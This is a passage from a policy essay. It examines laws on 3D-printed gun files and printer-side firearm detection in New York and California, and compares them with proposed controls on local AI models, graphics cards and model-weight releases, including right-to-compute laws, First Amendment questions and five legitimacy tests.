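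In August, the company's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that design files cannot make anything by themselves, because someone still has to supply the software, machine, materials and judgement. Under its proposed approach, courts would first accept such code as speech, and consider what the code does only when deciding whether a restriction is justified. The order matters because a government needs much stronger reasons to restrict speech than to restrict a tool. The docket, *No. 26-184* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026), listed New Jersey's opposition, filed on 25 November, but no decision yet on whether to hear the case.

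New York added its own offences in 2026. The New York State Association of Chiefs of Police's *Regulation of Convertible Pistols and Pistol Converters* says it is now a misdemeanour, with some exceptions, to knowingly give gun-making code to anyone who does not hold both a gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence. Possessing the code is a crime only if the person intends to make something illegal with it or to pass it to someone not allowed to have it. A journalist or hobbyist who keeps a copy without either intention should therefore be safe.

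Thirteen years of orders and lawsuits have not made files for 3D-printed guns hard to find. Blackman and Flores report that people downloaded Defense Distributed's files millions of times. The rules have made one well-known publisher screen its visitors, which may stop some casual downloads, but they have little effect on anonymous users who share the same files elsewhere.

### Rules on parts and people

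In 2022, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that regulates guns, extended the legal definition of a firearm to cover some kits and unfinished parts. Sellers of these items then had to get a licence, add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks.

The Supreme Court upheld the ATF's rule on gun kits and parts by seven to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). A beginner had turned one of the kits at issue into a working pistol in 21 minutes. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people call a flat-pack table a table before they put it together, so the word "weapon" in the Gun Control Act of 1968 can include an unfinished one. The Court decided only that the Act allowed the ATF to regulate at least some kits and parts. It did not consider whether the rule was constitutional.

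In August 2026, Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas held that key parts of the ATF's ghost gun rule were unconstitutional. The rule covers an unfinished part once a person can "readily" complete it, and the ATF weighs eight factors to decide this, including time, expertise and equipment. O'Connor found this too vague to tell people when a piece of plastic or metal becomes a firearm, TechSpot reports. The Washington Examiner's *Federal court strikes down Biden-era ATF ghost gun restrictions* reports that he also found that the rule violated the right to bear arms. The order protects only Defense Distributed and current and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, so people can gain its protection by joining the foundation.

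Even where the ATF's rule applies, it affects people who sell kits and parts, not someone who prints a frame from a free file. Federal law generally lets people make a gun for their own use without a serial number, as long as metal detectors can find it. But rules on sellers can still have a considerable effect. Polymer80, the best-known kit company, closed in 2024 after lawsuits by cities and states. Its customers lost the easiest way to make a gun at home, though some may have turned to printers.

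Some states go further and punish the maker. New Jersey and California both prohibit printing a gun without a manufacturer's licence.

Police can enforce these bans without inspecting anyone's computer, because the gun is evidence. If its owner carries it in a car, sells it or uses it in a crime, an officer may find it and see that it has no serial number. Someone who prints a gun and leaves it in a drawer is much harder to catch. And if the gun is found only after a shooting, the police are too late to prevent it. They say a printed gun was probably used to kill the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in New York in 2024.

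### The New York and California printer laws

New York became the first state to require checks in the printer itself when Governor Kathy Hochul signed its budget in May 2026. The main provisions are in *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026). A printer must refuse any job unless a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" has examined the file and found that it would not produce a firearm or an illegal part. The law also covers computer-controlled machines that cut parts from a solid block.

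California's governor signed a similar law on 26 September. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) leaves the first step to ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards for industry. Both laws take effect only if the technology proves feasible, but they differ in what happens if it does not.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine must refuse to make | Firearms, unfinished frames or receivers, other major components and parts that turn a gun into a machine gun | Firearms, including frames and receivers, and machine-gun conversion devices |
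| Who sets the standard | An expert working group makes recommendations and a state agency writes the rules | ASTM publishes a standard and the state's Department of Justice writes the rules |
| If the technology does not work | No rules until the group finds it feasible, with no final date | The department can stop checking for a standard after 1 July 2029 |
| Start of the sales ban | One year after the rules | One year after the rules |
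| Printers people already own | They can keep them but not sell them without the check | They can keep them but not sell them without the check |
| Exceptions | Buyers with both a gunsmith and a federal firearms licence, after written approval from the attorney general | Printers used only for film and theatre props; the department can add others |

New York has to convene the working group within 90 days of the law taking effect. The group then has a year to make its recommendations, and the agency has nine months to turn them into rules. If every step took the full time allowed, counting from late May 2026, the ban on selling printers without the check would start in about May 2029.

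California must start looking for an ASTM standard by July 2027 and check again every three months. If it finds one that shows the technology is feasible, the department has two years to write its own rules, and the ban starts a year after that. If the department takes the full two years, the ban would start between mid-2030 and mid-2032, depending on when ASTM publishes.

Companies help write ASTM's standards, so printer manufacturers could escape California's law by not agreeing on one before July 2029. New York's working group is harder to avoid, because the state appoints it and it can keep returning to the question. But once ASTM has published a standard, California can add stricter requirements of its own.

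New York's sales ban is in a separate section, *Three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026). The attorney general can ask a court to stop a seller, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. Only members of the gun industry face a civil penalty of $5,000 per product. The ban covers anyone who "shall sell or deliver" a printer, so a person who sells an old one online would also break the law. California's ban also covers second-hand sales, although an earlier version of the bill exempted private sales of older printers.

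Neither law makes it a crime for owners to disable the check. Earlier drafts of California's law would have made it a misdemeanour to knowingly disable or get around the technology "with intent to manufacture firearms" (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026). A hobbyist who replaced a printer's software to get smoother prints would not have committed the offence. The drafts also covered people who knowingly distributed altered printers, though a later draft covered them only if they intended to help others make guns illegally.

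The state Senate removed the offence before passing the bill, though GovBuddy's summary of the law still describes it. Removing it probably matters little, because anyone with the required intent was usually already planning a more serious crime. The offence would mainly have helped police who found an altered printer before its owner had made a gun, and only if they could prove the owner's intent.

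### Whether a printer can recognise a gun

A list of hashes would miss any slightly altered gun file, so New York and California need software that compares shapes. The software would measure features such as proportions, holes and hollow spaces, then look for similar parts in a library. New York allows its agency to build such a library, including scans of guns that police have seized, and to share it with printer companies.

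The June version of California's bill described putting the check in either the printer's firmware or the slicer. The firmware would examine the G-code before printing, but many cheap printers have a small processor that reads the instructions a few lines at a time, so it never has the whole shape to compare. The slicer does have the whole shape, but under that option the printer would accept jobs only from approved slicers, which would prevent people from using the free programs many of them prefer. The June bill also left room for designs that work with open-source software, and the final law leaves the choice to the standard.

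A strict check would block many harmless objects. A barrel is a tube, a magazine is a box, and a toy gun may have the same outline as a real one. Suppose people in a state print 5 million objects a year and 5,000 of them are gun parts. A check that caught 80 per cent of the gun parts and wrongly blocked 0.5 per cent of everything else would stop 4,000 gun parts and about 25,000 harmless objects.

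That error rate would be unacceptable for home searches, but a blocked print is much less intrusive. The owner of a harmless design could ask for a review or change the shape slightly. The errors would matter far more if the printer also reported each blocked job to the police, which neither law requires.

A loose check would be easy to fool. Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* gives the example of a user who prints a gun part attached to a model elephant, then cuts the part off. Software could search for suspicious parts within larger objects, but that takes more computing and produces more false alarms. A user could also print a part in two halves and glue them together. Photocopiers block copying of banknotes fairly reliably because central banks print a pattern of small rings on the notes for the machines to detect, but nobody designing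 an illegal gun part would add such a mark.

The legal line between a firearm and an unfinished part is no clearer than the technical one. New York wants printers to block unfinished frames. To do that, software would need a numerical version of the federal test for when an unfinished part counts as a firearm, which O'Connor found too vague for people to follow.

In April, while New York's plan was still a bill, the digital rights group EFF argued that the technology could not do what the law demanded and that people who wanted to print guns could build their own printers from widely available parts. It also objected to the liability for second-hand sellers. After the law passed, Mir (2026), in *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder*, described it as a mandate for surveillance and censorship. That description goes further than the law's text, which does not require printers to report what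 people make. But a check that depends on an online library could easily send designs to a company, which an inventor or artist might reasonably not want.

Adafruit, a New York electronics company, objects to any regulation of 3D printers. Techdirt's *New York's New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes the company as saying, "We prosecute people who make illegal things, not people who own tools." Neither printer law punishes ownership, but both would make a general-purpose tool less useful to millions of people to stop a small number from printing guns.

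Supporters reply that the check does not have to be perfect. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, has argued that rules on files and printers together create additional barriers. The June version of California's bill barred the state from requiring the software to catch every gun file, and required the state to set acceptable rates for both kinds of error. The state's police chiefs and medical association supported the final law.

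Supporters are probably right that the check would stop some beginners, who would download a well-known gun file, send it to a new store-bought printer and give up when it was blocked. People who print guns for sale have good reason to keep an old printer or replace the software on a new one, and they could publish disguised files for beginners to use. Americans own an estimated 434 million guns, so many people who failed to print one could get one some other way. The check would matter most for those who could not, such as teenagers without criminal contacts. Nobody can measure these effects yet, because no printer has to include the check before about 2029.

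### How well the comparison with local AI holds

With both printed guns and local AI, somebody publishes a file, and a general-purpose machine turns it into something the machine's owner could not easily have made before. The two cases differ at each of these steps.

| | Printed firearm | Local AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the file is for | Making one particular object | Thousands of tasks, nearly all lawful |
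| Who can make the file | A skilled hobbyist | A few companies, though many people can adapt a finished model |
| What the machine receives | The shape of the object, or instructions for building it | Numbers that do not reveal what the user asked |
| What comes out | A physical object with a fairly settled legal status | Text, pictures or code, whose legality depends on what they contain and how people use them |
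| What else the user needs | Metal parts and ammunition | Nothing for a fake picture; materials and practical skill for a biological weapon |

Screening is easier for a printer than for a graphics card because a printer can check a design before making anything and has to recognise only a limited class of objects. If shape-matching proves unworkable on printers, a similar duty on graphics cards would be hard to defend. Success on printers would show much less about graphics cards, because recognising a pistol frame does not help with recognising a dangerous conversation.

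Lawmakers who still want controls in consumer hardware could copy the condition that the technology must first be shown to be feasible, which avoids forcing companies to install something that does not work. They should give the decision to people who do not profit from either answer, which California has not quite done.

Banning the Liberator's design file takes little away from the public, because the file has few uses apart from making or studying a pistol. Banning a general AI model would take away a tool for writing, programming and medical research to prevent a small share of its uses. Lawmakers therefore need much stronger evidence of danger before they restrict a model. However, a rule that stops a developer from releasing a dangerous model could work better than a rule on gun files, because very few organisations can replace a withheld model, while any competent designer can replace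 a banned gun file.

Models adapted for one illegal purpose, such as the image generators that Britain's possession offence targets, are much more like gun files, because they have a single use and many people can make them. Unlike New York's offence for gun code, the British offence does not require proof of intent. The difference is reasonable, since a historian or engineer may have an innocent reason to study a printed pistol.

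The Third Circuit's ruling may also affect AI law, because its test depends on how people use code and what the code communicates. Most people who download a model never look at the weights and just load them into a program that runs the model. Weights used this way resemble the purely functional code that the court left unprotected. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study how a model works would have a stronger claim to be communicating ideas. A court that followed the ruling could therefore reach different answers about the same file, depending on who published it and why. A rule on releasing weights would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it allowed releases for that kind of research.

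## When a rule on private computing is legitimate

A court can uphold a rule on gun files or model weights that a state still ought not to make. The rule's legality depends on whether a legislature or agency has the power to make it, and its legitimacy depends on whether the state may rightly impose it, even on people who object. Its effectiveness depends on how much harm it prevents.

A rule can have one of these qualities without the others. The tribunal hearing Apple's case may decide that Britain's secret order was lawful, but Apple's customers could not object to an order the company was forbidden to mention. A ban on asking a local model for help with a murder would be easy to justify, but the police could rarely enforce it.

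Effectiveness also affects legitimacy, because a rule that fails imposes costs on the people who obey it and protects nobody. A rough calculation shows how much this matters even when the danger is enormous. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone using a home computer causes a disaster that kills a million people, which amounts to an expected 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that a built-in control adds $10 to the cost of each of the 47 million desktop graphics cards that manufacturers ship annually, or $470 million in total. American transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. By that standard, the control would have to prevent

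470 ÷ 13 ≈ 36 expected deaths a year,

or 3.6 per cent of the total. A control that ordinary gamers put up with and determined attackers remove might well prevent fewer. The risk and the price are invented, and the calculation leaves out lost privacy and freedom. But with any figures, a huge danger justifies a rule only to the extent that the rule reduces it.

### Five tests

Courts in Europe and Canada often judge limits on rights by their proportionality. They examine whether a measure has an important aim, helps to achieve it, restricts people no more than necessary and does more good than harm. With two further conditions, on authority and fairness, this approach gives five tests for a rule on private computing:

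1. **Serious harm to others.** The rule targets a grave harm to other people, and not bad taste or a risk that users take with their own lives.
2. **A real contribution.** The rule reduces that harm noticeably, even after some people evade it or switch to something else.
3. **No less intrusive means.** No other rule would achieve about as much while interfering less with people's homes, privacy and property.
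4. **Public and contestable authority.** An accountable body makes the rule openly, and the people it affects can challenge it before an independent court.
5. **A fair spread of burdens.** The costs fall mainly on those who create the risk or can best reduce it.

The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June illustrates the fourth test. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the Commerce Department issued the order on a Friday evening, after officials failed to persuade Anthropic to pause its latest releases. Its ban on foreign users covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

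An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog doubts that export law covered ordinary use of Fable. The law applies when someone releases a technology, which the department has traditionally taken to mean handing over something like source code. A person who asks Fable a question receives only an answer. Officials may have had good reasons to worry, but an improvised order on a doubtful legal basis gives a company little to argue against. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would accept government review before release if it covered only the biggest models and followed formal procedures that officials could not easily abuse.

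### The case against controls in the device

Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, made the best-known argument against controls on private computers in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to hackers (Doctorow, 2011). He compares two requests to a legislature. One is to ban hands-free phones in cars, which is reasonable enough to debate because a car without a phone is still a car. The other is to do something about wheels because bank robbers use them to escape, which fails because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers.

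A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, and engineers don't know how to build one that runs every program except a forbidden one. Lawmakers tend to overlook this and think of a program as a feature that a manufacturer can leave out. Engineers can only add software that watches the owner and blocks the forbidden program. Since owners would remove this software if they could, it also has to hide or resist removal, so Doctorow concludes that such controls always turn into spyware. Sony, for example, sold 6 million music CDs with hidden software that stopped people's computers from reading the songs in ways the company disliked.

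Doctorow's argument applies well to a graphics card that blocks certain models, because the card would need a hidden overseer of this kind. The argument is weaker against blocking programs in general. Antivirus software blocks programs, and people choose to install it because it serves their interests and they can switch it off. Doctorow objects to control by someone else, so he asks that owners be able to inspect and stop whatever runs on their machines. Rules on releasing weights do not control the owner's computer, so this objection does not apply to them.

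Doctorow also predicts that bans on programs will be wholly ineffective, though he expects some future programs to frighten him too. The evidence comes from music and film piracy, where millions of people wanted copies and one leaked file could supply them all. But far fewer people want to make a biological weapon, and stopping half of them would be valuable.

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain worried about devices that stay connected to their makers. His *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008) describes a patent case between TiVo and the satellite company EchoStar. In 2006 a Texas court ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes that customers already had at home. EchoStar could have done this with a software update. The order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain wrote, and the companies settled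 in 2011.

Courts have long had the power to seize illegal copies of a product, but they have used it on warehouses, because raiding millions of homes would cost too much and cause outrage. A tethered device removes that limit. Zittrain writes that such products become "rented instead of owned", since the maker can change them at any time, including on a court's order. Software also enforces a rule exactly as written, whereas police and prosecutors can overlook a trivial or excusable breach. On this view, a control that works well can be less legitimate than one that lets some breaches through.

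Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, replied on the Technology Liberation Front blog that Zittrain had posed a false choice, because open and tethered devices can exist side by side. Thierer has mostly been right. Many people use locked phones and games consoles, and anyone who wants an open machine can still buy a gaming computer. But a compulsory control on every new graphics card would remove the open alternative that his argument depends on.

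### Making a crime impossible

*Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) gives the subject its fullest legal treatment. Michael Rich, a law professor, calls a government measure an "impossibility structure" if it aims to make a crime effectively impossible to commit. Ordinary criminal law forbids an act but leaves people the choice to commit it, while an impossibility structure takes that choice away.

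In the 1970s, American regulators briefly required that new cars not start until the driver had fastened the seat belt. Drivers complained of Big Brother, and Congress took away the regulators' power to require the device. Rich's main example is a sensor that would detect alcohol and stop a drunk person from driving. In 2021, Congress told regulators to require technology against drunk driving in new cars, and they missed their November 2024 deadline.

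Rich lists several drawbacks besides expense and loss of privacy. The measure may fail against some people while burdening everyone else. It can block an illegal act that does more good than harm, such as someone slightly over the alcohol limit driving to hospital. It can also stifle debate about the law, because a bad law attracts less attention when nobody can break it and end up in court.

Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* quotes Professor Rich as accepting prevention for strict-liability crimes, which require no guilty intent. For most other crimes, he considers the threat to freedom of thought too great. A drunk-driving sensor measures a physical fact about the driver, but a program that monitored questions to a local model would have to judge what a person was thinking about, often long before they had decided to do anything. The question alone may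 not reveal their purpose, since a novelist and a poisoner may ask the same one.

### Right-to-compute laws

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows the government to restrict private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The definition of those resources includes hardware, algorithms and machine learning, so it seems to cover both a graphics card and a file of weights. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

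American courts call a standard like this strict scrutiny, and many laws fail it. But the Act lists several compelling interests, including addressing fraud and protecting people from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes. The list is explicitly open-ended, so a Montana court could also accept an interest in preventing biological attacks.

The Act would make it hard for Montana to license gaming cards or copy New York's checks on 3D printers. But it binds only state and local government, so the federal government could still control chips or model releases. A later Montana legislature could also change it. And because the Act protects only "lawful purposes", courts may have to decide whether lawmakers can avoid the test by making a particular use a crime.

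Other states have moved slowly. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state lawmakers, has published one essentially identical to Montana's, according to the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. The New Hampshire House passed a bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026). An Ohio committee approved an amended bill in June, but FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) lists no vote by the full House.

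Barkley and Chinault argue for right-to-compute laws in *Right to Compute Explained*. They imagine a family that must get special approval because its home server or local AI system is too powerful. They think the state should regulate harmful conduct, not computing capacity itself, and should need a strong and specific reason to restrict lawful computing. They concede that California's vetoed bill SB 1047 applied only to the largest developers, but argue that it would have made lower thresholds easier to introduce later. Their argument gets some support from the people who drafted a treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect that a cap on chips would eventually have to shrink to the level of home computers.

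Critics see right-to-compute laws as a gift to the technology industry. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* notes that the bills appeared as large companies were racing to build data centres. Montana's law partly addresses this complaint by listing nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest, but it protects a company's computers as well as a family's. A law covering only equipment in private homes would serve the family in Barkley and Chinault's example with much less risk of shielding large companies.

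### The case for prevention

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. He allowed governments to act before the harm happened. He wrote that a government could rightly ban poisons if their only use were murder. Because they also have innocent uses, he preferred requiring labels and having sellers record who bought what, how much and why. He also warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it.

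Mill's reasoning would support Britain's offence of possessing a model adapted for child abuse images, because such a model has no innocent use. For graphics cards, it would justify at most a record of some sales. A register of all owners is closer to Mill's register of poison sales than it first appears, but gaming cards are sold too often for a suspicious sale to stand out, as one could among the rarer sales of poison.

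Owners have never been completely free to use their property as they like. Car owners must register their vehicles and keep the brakes working. European Union law bars members of the public from buying hydrogen peroxide stronger than 12 per cent without a licence, because bomb-makers can use it, but anyone can buy weaker solutions as antiseptic or hair bleach. These rules weaken Barkley and Chinault's case for regulating conduct instead of capacity. With explosives, most of the danger comes from capacity, and a concentration limit protects the public with little inconvenience to ordinary buyers. A limit on model weights could work similarly if tests could separate the few dangerous models from the rest.

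Radio is a closer comparison, because modern radios are computers whose software determines what they transmit. In 2016 the router manufacturer TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle an American investigation into routers that users could set to transmit at illegal power levels. TP-Link had already begun to block owners from installing other software on new models. In the settlement, it agreed to look for a way to allow such software while still enforcing the power limits. This is possible because a chip can restrict power and frequency without examining the signal's content. No comparable quantity separates a dangerous question to a language model from a harmless one.

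Some harms are also too large to deal with afterwards. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 why safety rules can work better than lawsuits when the person responsible could not pay for the damage or would probably not be sued. Someone with $100,000 who causes $1 billion of damage can pay for only one ten-thousandth of it. The threat of prison has similar limits, especially for an attacker who expects to die. This argument supports acting early against a biological attack, but not inside the home computer if a supplier of materials or a model's developer can act instead.

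### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a rule on publishing model weights may also restrict speech, which would make it much harder to defend in court. Vagle considers the question open. The earlier rulings on Bernstein's encryption program and on files for 3D-printed guns do not settle it, because they were about code, whereas a model also produces answers in ordinary language.

Barthold (2026) starts from those answers in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*. The Supreme Court has often held that Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source. It has also protected editorial choices, most recently those of social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barthold argues that a developer makes such choices when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails. If courts agreed, a law requiring developers to remove certain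 biology texts from their training data would interfere with an editorial decision, and a ban on a model would affect the rights of its users as well as its developer.

Barthold's argument is persuasive when applied to a ban on models that express unwelcome political opinions, but less so when applied to a ban on one dangerous skill. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed the families of murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the book's detailed instructions, which the publisher had admitted were intended to help criminals. The developer of a general model normally has no such intention, so the case shows only that protection for instructions has limits.

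Requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, meaning that the state stops speech before it happens, and American judges distrust prior restraints more than almost any other restriction. In 1979 a judge accepted that the danger might justify one and temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information and made the restraint pointless. A ban on a model could become pointless in the same way if a foreign developer released an equivalent.

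Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board, provides a starting point. The Supreme Court held that the board had to approve a film or go to court within a short fixed period, that the court had to decide promptly, and that the board had to prove the film was unprotected.

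Applied to weights, these conditions could work as follows:

1. The regulator publishes the dangerous abilities it tests for and the results that count as a failure.
2. It has a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, to clear a model or ask a judge to block it.
3. It has to prove the danger, and the developer can examine and dispute the evidence.
4. If the regulator misses its deadline, the developer may publish.

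The last condition carries more risk for a model than for a film, because nobody can withdraw published weights. The law could therefore let a judge extend the period briefly when early tests look alarming. Some test questions about pathogens would also have to stay secret, but a judge and independent experts with security clearance could see them. These protections would make a licensing system slower and more expensive, but also much more likely to survive a lawsuit and harder for officials to use against a company they disliked.

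Lighter duties may also face legal challenges. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test case. A duty to show test results to a regulator in confidence may be easier to defend than a duty to publish them.

### Who carries the burden and who gains power

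One reason to regulate a company that publishes a model, but not the people who run it at home, is that the company has more control. Its decision to publish affects every later user, and it has the staff and equipment to test the model first. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, argues that each person or company should answer for the choices it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, websites for telling users where a file came from, and users, including those at home, for deliberate misuse.

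Buytaert also worries that only the largest companies could afford to comply with strict rules, which would protect them from competitors and make everyone else depend on systems they cannot inspect. A cheap first test for every model would reduce this danger, and a regulator could also pay for small developers' full tests. The regulator should not exempt a dangerous model just because its developer is small, since anyone can download the weights regardless of who made them.

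The AI companies' positions deserve some suspicion. Masnick (2026), in *open weights*, a collection of posts on Techdirt, points out that OpenAI and Google signed the industry letter defending open weights only after people noticed their absence. Anthropic, which did not sign, has never released an open-weight model. A company that sells access to hosted models gains if customers cannot run a free one. Its safety concerns may still be valid, but this conflict of interest is a good reason for someone other than its staff or competitors to set the tests.

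If people could use capable AI only through hosted services, a few companies could decide which questions got answers, and a government could influence all of them with a few phone calls. The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows how suddenly customers can lose access. A local model gives people some protection because it works without anyone's permission. It also gives customers an alternative, which limits how badly a company can treat them before they leave.

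Local models do much less to limit the power that comes from owning the best AI. A home model a year behind the leaders does not let a household, or even a small country, compete with a company that has a better model and a data centre full of chips. Home users also rely on a few developers, several of them Chinese, to keep publishing weights. Concern about concentrated power is therefore a good reason to preserve home use, but a weak reason to oppose duties on the companies with the strongest models, since those duties restrain the most powerful people in the industry.

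Spreading a dangerous ability widely does not make power more equal. If any small group could start an epidemic, each such group would have power over everyone else, and governments would probably respond with far more surveillance than a release test involves.

### Four rules judged by the tests

The table applies the tests to one rule of each kind. The release duty requires developers to test strong models for a short list of dangerous abilities and withhold any that fail. The ownership cap is the proposed treaty limit, equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The chip control makes gaming cards reject models not on an approved list. The possession offence is Britain's ban on possessing image generators made or adapted to produce child abuse images.

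| Test | Release duty | Ownership cap | Chip control | Possession offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to others | Passes if the list is short | Depends on disputed forecasts | Passes | Passes |
| Real contribution | Probably passes while few developers can train such models | Passes for large training runs only | Doubtful, and likely to fade | Passes, mostly against suppliers and existing suspects |
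| No less intrusive means | Passes | Passes now, fails if the cap falls to one card | Fails | Passes |
| Public and contestable authority | Passes with published standards and court review | Depends on how the treaty handles appeals | Fails unless owners can contest the list | Passes |
| Fair spread of burdens | Mostly passes | Passes at its present level | Fails | Mostly passes |

The release duty does well, though it meets some criteria only conditionally, and it requires nothing of people at home. Buytaert would let a government block a model only on clear evidence that release would make a catastrophe much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous. His standard is sensible for a ban, but officials can rarely have clear evidence unless someone has tested the model, so the standard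 for requiring a test should be lower than the standard for acting on its result. The duty's main weakness is still foreign competition, because with untested models arriving from abroad, it could burden domestic developers without making anyone safer.

People will disagree about the ownership cap because they disagree about the danger. A limit of 37 top gaming cards, which almost no household would notice, will seem very mild to anyone who thinks a secret training run could lead to human extinction, but those who find that forecast far-fetched will see a worldwide inspection system with no adequate purpose. Because the evidence is so contested, an elected legislature should make the decision openly and set a date to reconsider it. The law should also require a new vote to lower the cap. Otherwise, people who accepted a limit on small data centres could later have their own homes inspected.

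The chip control fails for reasons that better engineering would only partly address. Every owner would pay for it and lose some control over their own machine, while the people it targets would have the most reason to keep an old card or defeat a new one. If the control were impossible to remove, it would contribute more to safety, but whoever kept the approved list could decide what software millions of people may run. A legislature could reduce that risk by letting owners appeal against a refusal, though a hobbyist with a home-made model would be unlikely to go to court. Testing models before release and policing the sale of dangerous materials interfere with far fewer people.

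A location check on exported data-centre chips could pass all five tests, because it affects a few companies and cannot reveal what a chip computes.

Britain's possession offence is legitimate because it is narrow. The files it covers have no lawful use that needs protection, apart from authorised testing, and the police normally need a reason to suspect someone before they search a home. The burden of proof is least fair to a person who downloads such a file by accident and has to prove it was an accident. The law would be better if prosecutors had to disprove an innocent explanation once the defendant had offered some evidence for it.

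The offence would no longer be legitimate if a legislature extended it to any general model that could help with a serious crime. Millions of people would then illegally possess a file they use for ordinary work, and in the United States *Stanley*'s protection of private reading might apply to them. The police could not search all those homes, and *Kyllo* limits how they can look inside from the street, so they would prosecute only the few owners they happened to find.
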